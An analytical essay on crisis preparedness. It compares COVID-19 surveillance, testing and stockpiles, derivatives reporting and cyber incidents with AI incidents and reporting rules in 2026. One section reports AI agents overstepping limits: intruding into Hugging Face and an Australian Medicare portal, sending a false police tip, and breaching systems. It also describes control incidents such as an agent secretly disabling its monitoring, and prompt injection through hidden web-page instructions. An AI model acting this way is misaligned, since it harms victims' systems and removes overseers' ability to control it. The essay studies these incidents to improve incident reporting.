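Hospitals in Wuhan identified cases of unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019, and the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* traces how the news spread. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and the notices leaked online. Medical workers, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, were already trading messages about the cases in chat groups. On 31 December, a machine translation of a Chinese news report appeared on ProMED, an open-access service for early news of outbreaks. Staff at WHO headquarters saw the post and told their office in China to ask the government to verify it. The Wuhan commission made its first public statement the same day, reporting 27 cases.

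The early warning therefore depended heavily on leaks, journalists and volunteers. Shostack and Dykstra see such informal networks as one of the main lessons of COVID-19 for cyber security, where professionals also rely on personal contacts and private chat channels.

WHO then took until 30 January to declare an international emergency. An independent panel co-chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, judged this too slow, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. The panel said WHO's alert system seemed to come from an "earlier analogue era", and also blamed WHO's lack of resources and authority over its member states.

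An outbreak that doubles every three days doubles ten times in a month, growing roughly a thousandfold. Not all of that growth can be attributed to WHO, because governments still had to act on its declaration. Britain locked down 53 days after the declaration. Firstpost reported that Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 a "lost month".

Part of the reason was that British decision-makers did not appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which covers political decision-making, attributes this to limited testing and weak surveillance. The health department's misleading assurances made the problem worse. Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, wrote that, according to the report, containment had failed by 12 March, but scientific advisers did not recommend a change of policy because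 they did not know how widespread the virus was. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought.

Officials also underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published extracts from a paper that the Chief Medical Officer sent the Prime Minister on 18 March. London had 800 intensive care beds, and just over 100 were already occupied. The paper assumed that numbers doubled every five to six days and predicted that normal capacity would be full in 15 days, after three doublings. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) later used death records to estimate an early growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.7 days, which would have filled the beds in about eight days. A week's delay would multiply the epidemic by about 2.4 on the official assumption and by about six on Dropkin's estimate, so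 ministers using the official figure would have seriously underestimated the effect of waiting. The blog julesandjames (2023) argues from the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, that its members did not correct their estimate of the doubling time to three days until 23 March, the day the Prime Minister announced the lockdown.

The United States also had trouble tracking the outbreak, because its tests were faulty and its systems for moving data were poor. Shostack and Dykstra note that some health authorities still sent case reports by fax, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been moving to integrated electronic systems for decades and still hadn't finished.

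The Inquiry concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier, and that doing so would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48 percent. The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which fitted a model of transmission in care homes, hospitals and the wider community to data on deaths, admissions and tests, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, while locking down a week later increased them to 132,800.

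So in this model a week's difference in timing changed the death toll by a factor of two or three, well below the factor of five that doubling every three days would give. The most likely explanation is that growth had already begun to slow before the lockdown, as people responded to the news and the government's advice. The epidemic in care homes, which accounted for an estimated 28 percent of deaths, was also partly separate, and transmission there kept rising for a while after the lockdown began.

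Timing has large effects in other models too. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculates that introducing measures in England a week earlier would have led to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. In a German model described in the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, moving social distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold.

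Wood and Wit (2021) challenged the British estimate in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, for which they rebuilt the model that Knock and colleagues had used. In the original, the trend in transmission could change only at 12 dates, which the modellers had matched to government announcements and interventions. Wood and Wit let the data determine when it changed. They found that R, the average number of people each infected person infects, had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown, so that the epidemic was already shrinking. They also pointed out that the original model left out infections caught in hospital and transmission before symptoms appear. They concluded that the model could not soundly be used to estimate how many people would have died with a different lockdown date, but they did not claim that the lockdown had no effect.

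The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, also found that the Inquiry's executive summary had wrongly attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed to the regulator that the calculation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The regulator also considered it too strong to say that modelling had "established" the result. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

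These objections weaken the estimate more than the case for acting early. If Wood and Wit are right, the voluntary measures did much to reduce infections and the lockdown did less. But if those measures had come a week earlier, fewer people would have been infected when they began, and the Inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The figure of 23,000 is best read as a rough estimate, from one disputed model, of the deaths caused by delaying the main measures by a week.

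### Hidden debts and hidden intruders

In 2008, regulators lacked a different kind of information. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. Banks negotiated most derivatives privately, in pairs. Each bank knew its own contracts but not what its partners owed to everyone else. Suppose bank A owes money to bank B, and B owes money to bank C. If A fails, B may be unable to pay C, but C cannot foresee this without knowing about B's dealings with A. When many banks are in C's position, they may all stop lending at once, even to sound banks.

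No regulator had a full list of the contracts either. As a result, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to work out Lehman's exposures a month before the firm failed, and officials understood little about AIG's exposures until it was nearly bankrupt.

In September 2009, the leaders of the Group of 20 large economies agreed that firms should report all such contracts to trade repositories, central databases open to regulators. The United States put this into law in 2010 and the European Union in 2012. Firms report the two parties, the type of contract and its size, and update the report as the contract changes. Regulators also introduced a unique code for each firm, since the same bank might otherwise appear under several names. In principle, an official worried about one bank can now look up all its contracts and add up what it owes each of the other parties.

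In practice there are several repositories, and regulators in one country cannot always see data held in another. The rules were also slow to arrive. Archegos, an American investment firm, had made enormous bets on shares through derivatives with several banks. None of the banks knew the full size of its positions before it collapsed in March 2021. US rules on reporting that type of derivative took effect that November, eleven years after Congress had called for them. Still, repositories have an advantage over incident reports because firms file the data in normal times, so nobody has to recognise a crisis first.

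Cyber defenders often depend on victims to disclose attacks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, including several US government departments. The updates went out from March, but the campaign came to light only in December, when the security company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its systems. Five days later it traced the intrusion to SolarWinds. Federal agencies with large security budgets had missed the hackers for months, and learned of them because FireEye chose to admit an embarrassing failure. In 2022, Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours.

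People willing to report a problem also need someone to report it to. In May 2026, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found CISA's own cloud access keys in a public code repository. Nine emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the leak only when a reporter called, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The researcher had also tried CISA's official portal, but it was meant for flaws affecting the wider public, not CISA itself. The agency then lost more time because it had to write a plan for this type of incident while responding to it. Soon afterwards, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish clear contact details and to acknowledge reports within two or three business days.

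### The AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of summer 2026 involved similar delays, and again a victim was the first to disclose what had happened. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed on 16 July that attackers had broken into its systems. The attack had run from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its report on the incident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its account of the agents' behaviour on 26 August.

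For four days, the attack was public but OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, did not know it was involved. Hugging Face could repair its own systems during that time, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source or search its records for other victims.

The second case took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the incident and the time it then took to report it. A legal deadline for reporting can shorten only the second part.

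Some other delays were mostly failures to notice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that, by Anthropic's own account, went undetected for 72 days. The column also says that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its model Gemini in May. It counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and puts the likely total at more than 80. The larger figure deserves some caution because it is the columnist's own tally and Mitiga sells protection against such incidents. The long delays are harder to dismiss because they are similar across several companies.

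The 84-day delay in the Medicare portal case did harm because, during that time, the Australian government had no reason to check what the agent had seen or changed, or whether its other systems had the same weakness. The delay formula does not apply here, because there is no sign that the intrusion was doubling.

For an agent that was copying itself, automatic shutdown would matter more than prompt reporting, as with Slammer. If its copies doubled every six hours, a rate chosen only for illustration, one copy would become 4,096 in three days unless the agent ran out of computers or money. Participants at a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that automated attacks and agent failures might unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Reports would still help other developers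 prevent similar incidents.

### Who must report what

Developers of advanced AI now face several overlapping reporting rules. Most of them define an incident by the damage it causes.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What triggers a report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
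| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Serious safety incident | 72 hours |
| US *Key Practices* | Voluntary | Control incident or near miss | Public disclosure as early as feasible |

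The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices.

California's definition is narrower. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade controls, that also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and hurts nobody may fall outside California's reporting duty, even though regulators would want to hear about such an event before a worse one happens.

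The time limits generally start when the developer learns of the incident or its model's part in it, so a developer that discovers an intrusion after 72 days and reports it the next day has met every deadline in the table. The length of the limit also matters, because a harm that doubles every three days would grow 32-fold in 15 days but only double in the 72 hours New York allows.

The voluntary American practices cover more kinds of event. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, published ten recommendations for developers who train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because a recent executive order requires it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

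In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a control incident is one in which an AI agent takes significant, "uninstructed" actions that break explicit or implicit limits, which either define its task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. The incident need not harm outsiders, so an agent that secretly disables its own monitoring would count. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident has an AI system as its source and may not involve hacking. For example, an agent might make payments that nobody authorised.

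A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, engineers might discover that a test machine meant to be offline has been connected to the internet for a week, though no agent used the connection. This would be a near miss to report, and they could fix the problem before it caused any damage.

The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply when a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The TechRadar column objects that this leaves a blind spot. A company whose systems an agent has damaged needs the same help whether the agent was tricked or departed from its instructions by itself, and may be unable to tell which happened. A duty to warn victims should therefore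 depend on what the agent did to them. The narrower definition is still useful for research, because the two problems need different remedies.

The column's further complaint, that the practices neglect victims because they are aimed mainly at developers, is only partly fair. The agencies ask developers to create channels for outsiders to report incidents, which might have helped Hugging Face. They also recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with the people responding. A summary in the National Law Review sets out these steps and says that developers should then give NIST and the NSA details of control incidents and near misses, beyond what the law already requires. But all of these steps are voluntary, and victims have no right to demand them.

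### Too many reports, or too few

Agents make many small errors, so if a broad duty required developers to report every one, officials would have to search thousands of reports for the few that mattered. CISA and its allies similarly warn that companies may overlook or undervalue reports of software flaws that arrive through ordinary customer support. The American practices address this by asking developers to agree on severity scores in advance. A government could then require immediate reports of the worst events and monthly totals for the rest. The totals would be useful because a steady rise in near misses may be the only warning before a serious incident. A regulator without technical staff would gain little from either kind of report.

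Liability gives developers a reason to follow the voluntary practices, but it may discourage them from sharing what they learn from incidents. The National Law Review article predicts that courts and others will come to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably by comparing its conduct with those practices. It also advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings out of court. Another problem is that a developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents than a careless competitor and so look worse, just as countries that counted COVID-19 deaths more thoroughly could look worse than others.

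To make reporting safer than staying silent, a law could bar the use of a prompt near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it and impose heavy penalties for concealing a control incident. The law should not excuse the harm itself, because developers would then have less reason to prevent it. CISA and its allies similarly recommend that companies assure outside researchers in writing that good-faith testing will not count as illegal hacking.

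The need for secrecy is the most reasonable objection, at least for a short time, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help the next attacker. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and requires the state to publish anonymised summaries once a year. The federal agencies recommend that developers share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company can usually name the affected product, or tell other likely victims what to look for, well before it is safe to explain exactly how the attack worked. An annual summary is much too slow for such warnings. Confidential reports protect other people only if the official who receives them passes on a warning. In Wuhan, the hospital notices of 30 December reached the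 outside world because somebody leaked them.

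## Stockpiles, testing and surge capacity

A warning is useful only if people have the means to act on it. In March 2020, governments knew that hospitals needed masks, tests and ventilators, but most could not get enough. A country can prepare for a jump in demand by storing finished goods, or by arranging for factories and laboratories to expand quickly. A stockpile is available the same day but runs out, while extra production takes weeks or months to start but can continue as long as the crisis lasts.

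### Why countries buy too little

Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic in any one year is one in 30. The chance of one during a minister's four years in office is then 1 − (29/30)^4, or about 13 percent. The minister has to pay for a stockpile every year and will probably leave office before anyone needs it. Medical goods also expire. If masks last five years, the country will on average throw away several full stocks before it uses one, and critics will call that waste.

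In this example, an idle stockpile is still worth buying if it would save more than 30 times its annual cost when the pandemic comes. But the people who would pay for it are often not the people who would benefit. A hospital that keeps six months of masks pays the whole cost of storing them, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the hospital who avoid infection.

Manufacturers have even less reason to keep spare capacity. Lean production means holding few parts and matching output closely to normal orders, which makes goods cheaper but leaves no room for a surge in demand. Shostack and Dykstra cite an estimate that chip shortages during the pandemic cut car production by 9.5 million vehicles. They suggest that a serious flaw in the large routers that connect the internet could cause a similar shortage if the routers had to be replaced. Router makers are set up to deliver a handful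 a day, so an order for thousands could exhaust the stock and use up components that other industries need. A shortage also affects every buyer at once, and governments may make it worse by banning exports, as many did with medical goods in 2020.

### Masks, ventilators and protective equipment

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's store of medicines and medical equipment, gave out about 85 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. The stockpile's managers never replaced most of the masks. When COVID-19 arrived, they had about 12 million, or about a third of one percent of the 3.5 billion that the Department of Health and Human Services estimated a severe pandemic could require in a year.

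The stockpile's budget was roughly half a billion dollars a year. For much of the 2010s, nearly half of it went to one company's anthrax vaccine, according to The New York Times. Anthrax is a plausible weapon, and no commercial market would keep a vaccine for it available. But this spending also fits the planning scenarios of the 2000s, most of which were about terrorism.

The US government tried to fix its ventilator shortage well before 2020. In 2010 it hired Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, to design a portable model costing less than $3,000, when similar machines cost over $10,000. Officials planned to buy up to 40,000. In 2012 Covidien, a much larger manufacturer, bought Newport. Two years later, Covidien asked to leave the contract because it was not profitable enough, and the government agreed. The government then turned to Philips, which won regulatory clearance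 for its design in 2019 but had delivered none of the 10,000 machines on order when the pandemic began. In April 2020, the government agreed to pay Philips about $15,000 each for 43,000 ventilators of another model, almost five times the price in the earlier order. It later cancelled most of the 43,000.

The programme had lost four years because a single supplier lost interest. Officials could have limited the damage by paying two companies to develop designs, or by writing a contract that a new owner of the supplier could not easily abandon.

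Britain's stockpile for an influenza pandemic did not contain the gowns staff needed when treating COVID-19 patients. Government advisers had recommended adding gowns in June 2019, but officials had not yet bought any. The National Audit Office calculated that between February and July 2020 the health department spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment, which would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

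Even with a £10 billion premium on emergency buying, it is unclear whether Britain should have bought everything in advance. Replacing a £2.5 billion stock every five years would cost £15 billion over 30 years, before paying for warehouses. On price alone, emergency buying once in 30 years would be slightly cheaper. A stock big enough for the first two or three months is easier to justify, because that is when prices are highest and new factories have not yet opened. It would also protect staff during weeks when supplies cannot be bought at any price.

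Much of what Britain bought in a hurry then lost its value. In its accounts for 2020–21, the department wrote down £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on protective equipment that year. Falling market prices accounted for £4.7 billion of this. Another £2.6 billion was for goods unsuitable for the health service, about £0.7 billion for defective goods, and about £0.75 billion for goods likely to expire before use.

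These losses have different causes. Buyers should generally expect prices to fall after a shortage, and the goods may still have protected people. Equipment that nurses cannot safely wear is a bad purchase. Officials had also created a high-priority lane for suppliers that ministers, members of parliament and senior officials recommended. About one in ten of these suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. A list of suppliers whose products officials had already checked would have reduced the delay and the temptation to rely on personal contacts.

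### Testing in the United States and South Korea

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first COVID-19 cases on 20 January 2020. On 4 February, regulators in each country authorised a first test for emergency use. Six weeks later, Reuters counted about 290,000 people tested in South Korea and about 60,000 tests in the United States, which has over six times the population. South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing per person.

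The American test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which sent kits to state laboratories in early February. Within days, many of the laboratories found that the kits gave unreliable results. One component was contaminated and another had a design flaw. University and hospital laboratories could have largely made up for the mistake, since they knew how to make their own tests. They could normally use such tests without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but once the government had declared an emergency, the FDA required each laboratory to obtain an authorisation. The rule was meant to protect patients from bad tests, but it left the country dependent on the CDC's faulty kits. The FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February, 25 days after authorising the CDC's test.

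South Korea avoided this dependence because it had already suffered a testing failure. In 2015, a traveller brought back Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus. It spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. At first, testing depended heavily on government laboratories, and companies had no quick legal way to offer their own tests.

South Korea's government then changed the law so that regulators could quickly authorise unapproved tests in an emergency. It also strengthened its disease control agency and gave investigators wider powers to trace patients' movements. The country already had capable biotechnology companies, and the new procedure gave them a reason to prepare because they could now sell a test during an outbreak.

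On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, health officials met representatives of about 20 companies, asked them to develop tests and promised rapid approval. The first company received authorisation eight days later. Private laboratories joined in, and by mid-March the country could process about 20,000 tests a day.

Testing alone doesn't explain why South Korea had few deaths in 2020, because the country also traced contacts energetically and most people there wore masks. The comparison is stronger evidence about how to increase testing, since the two countries started on the same dates and both had advanced laboratories. The crucial difference was that South Korea had arranged in advance to use many test producers.

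A government also shouldn't suspend its standards. In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior review. Many performed poorly, and the FDA tightened the rules again in May. South Korea kept a review but made it much faster, which required regulators to have the procedure and staff ready.

### Operation Warp Speed

The United States bought vaccines far more successfully than it bought tests. Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, aimed to produce 300 million doses by January 2021. Vaccine development usually takes years, partly because companies wait for one stage to succeed before paying for the next. Officials could shorten the process by paying for several stages at once, although they could not speed up the body's response to a vaccine.

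They began by choosing a main portfolio of six candidates, two from each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi made the protein itself.

The government then signed large contracts that differed in who took the risk. Moderna received public money for trials as well as an order for doses. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine was authorised. An advance purchase like this guarantees the company a buyer but costs the public nothing if the vaccine fails.

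Meanwhile, companies prepared factories and started making doses before the trials had finished. If trials take eight months and production takes six, doing both at once cuts the total from 14 months to eight, but companies may have to destroy all the doses if the trial fails. Officials also helped companies obtain scarce materials and planned delivery while the trials were running. Shostack and Dykstra point out that a pharmacist was a key member of the team that designed distribution through private pharmacy chains, and they think unexpected people will matter just as much in a severe cyber emergency.

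The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Production fell well short of the target, and only about 64 million doses had been released by the end of January. The programme still delivered effective vaccines years sooner than the usual process would have.

Buying several vaccine candidates raises the chance that at least one will work. If each of six candidates has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that all six fail is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 88 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single candidate.

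But the six vaccines were not independent, because they all trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that this approach could work and, if it could, each vaccine had a 50 percent chance of success. Each vaccine would still have a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^6), or about 59 percent.

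The expected number of successes is 1.8 in both cases. Sharing a design doesn't change that average, but it makes the vaccines more likely to succeed or fail together. In the second example, adding more spike vaccines could not raise the chance of any success above 60 percent, but adding one with a different target might. The shared approach did work, and at least one regulator eventually authorised each of the six.

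### When waste is worth paying for

A programme like this will probably waste some money. If each of the six vaccines has a 30 percent chance of success, about four should fail, and the government will have paid for some of their doses. A buyer deciding whether to fund another candidate should look at how much it raises the chance of at least one success. In the independent case, the sixth raises that chance by 0.7^5 × 0.3, or about five percentage points. If it costs $2 billion, it is worth funding when a successful vaccine is worth more than about $40 billion. In the example with a shared target, the sixth adds less than one point, so a successful vaccine would have to be worth over $210 billion.

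Even the higher figure was small compared with the pandemic's harm. Congress's March 2020 relief law cost about $2.2 trillion, and a vaccine that saved a tenth of that sum would have justified paying for the sixth candidate, even without counting lives saved. The same calculation would not justify six candidates for every imaginable disease, because most of those diseases will never cause a pandemic.

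The stronger part of the waste objection is that standby capacity may fail when it is needed. Starting in 2012, the government paid Emergent BioSolutions for eight years to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for emergencies. When the company used it to make COVID-19 vaccines, contamination ruined up to 15 million Janssen doses. A buyer can reduce this risk by inspecting the factory, ordering small batches in normal years, and withholding part of the price until the goods pass a test.

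### What would have to surge in an AI shock

An AI shock could create sudden demand for at least four things.

Incident responders investigate an attack, remove the intruder and help restore service. Many organisations pay a security company a retainer so that its staff will come when needed. Such a company might have five teams for 100 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of an incident in a given week. If each incident occupies one team for a week and incidents are independent, five teams are enough in more than 99.9 percent of weeks. But if one AI-assisted worm hits 40 clients at once, 35 have to wait. Retainers, like a portfolio of similar vaccines, fail when the risks are correlated. A government that counts each contract as separate capacity will count the same teams many times.

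Patching staff write, test and install software fixes. Maintainers approve changes to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many are volunteers, though large companies and hospitals depend on their work.

Defenders need trusted computing power, meaning machines they know to be free of the intruder or the faulty model, to examine evidence, rebuild services and run defensive AI. They can reinstall software quickly if the hardware survives, as it did at Saudi Aramco. Shostack and Dykstra note that the company might have had to replace 30,000 machines if the attackers had also overwritten the basic software that starts each computer. A reserve of clean equipment, or a contract that gives hospitals priority at a data centre, has to be in place before everyone else wants the same machines.

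Manual fallback lets an organisation keep working without its computers. A hospital needs paper forms, printed medicine lists and enough nurses who have practised using them. Technicians also need to be able to repair machines by hand, as they did after the CrowdStrike outage. Being able to stop using a system is also a defence. In October 2026, security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). An organisation with no manual fallback can hardly take its systems offline. The Bank of England is working with banks on what The Straits Times describes as deep cyber-recovery options, because they can no longer assume that their defences will withstand AI-enabled attacks.

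### The patching bottleneck of 2026

Patching staff are already needed. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that software suppliers had less time than before to repair flaws. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) write in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that in more than 70 percent of reported cases so far that year, suppliers had almost no time to patch before attackers struck. That was more than double the share in 2021, when suppliers typically had close to 300 days. The share had risen by 20 percentage points in one year, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Financial Times, defines these cases more exactly as those in which attackers exploited the flaw on or before the day it was disclosed. By this measure, the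 share was about 20 percent in 2018.

The IMF's percentage covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a tiny minority of those disclosed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but the group saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports. Defenders therefore do not have to fix every flaw at once if they can tell which ones attackers are likely to exploit.

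Google's figures also differ from the IMF's on zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the supplier has a patch ready. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that zero-day attacks rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.5 to 18 a month. Zero-days therefore fell from about three-quarters of exploited flaws to about three-fifths, whereas the IMF's measure rose. The two may differ because they use different records and because the IMF's definition includes attacks on the day of disclosure. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study newly published patches and flaw descriptions, then quickly building attacks on anyone who has not updated.

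The surge capacity needed depends on whether attacks come before or after a flaw is disclosed. Installing patches faster helps against attacks that follow disclosure, but it cannot stop the first attack on an unknown flaw. Against that attack, defenders have to find the flaw first or limit the damage an intruder can cause.

Patching is currently slow. Half of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit remain unpatched after 87 days, and half of other flaws after 107 days, according to February 2026 data from the credit rating agency Moody's (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The security company Detectify found that 86 to 97 percent of the open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were over 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). That figure overstates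 how long a typical repair takes, because quickly fixed flaws drop off the list while neglected ones accumulate. Attackers usually need only days, according to data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 the company offered selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks without human help. It withheld the model from the public so that these partners could repair important software first. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress now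 depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company found 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 high-severity or critical. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent deserved the high rating, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. If the checked sample was representative, roughly 3,900 of the 6,202 were high-severity or critical.

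Repairs to the open-source projects came slowly. By 22 May maintainers had patched 97 flaws, according to an AI-assisted research note by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security company.

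| Date in 2026 | Findings in open-source software | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The total number of findings is a poor basis for a fix rate, because most are candidates that nobody has checked and maintainers cannot fix a flaw before they hear of it. Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the roughly 5,100 findings that had reached them by November, down from 6 percent in May. Some fixes may be missing from these figures, because Anthropic updates its public record irregularly and published no update between May and September.

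Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing the model, but it controls its own code and has paid engineers to repair it. Early access seems to have worked well for organisations with the staff to use it, and much less well for the volunteers on whom many others depend.

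### Whether AI can supply its own defenders

AI labour could in principle surge much faster than human labour. Training an incident responder takes years, while starting another copy of a model takes little time if computing power is available. A model can also search code, test whether a flaw is real and draft a repair. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI can strengthen defence, but warns that attacks and countermeasures could move faster than people can respond.

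Evidence from 2026 suggests that speeding up one task mostly moves the backlog to the next. By 8 October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). At the average pace since April, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two years. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and sort them themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

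This saves Anthropic time but makes more work for the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Curl has been heavily examined, so new flaws may be unusually hard to find there, and his results do not show that most reports to other projects are wrong. But they do show how a surge of free reports can take up the limited time of the maintainers it was meant to help. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

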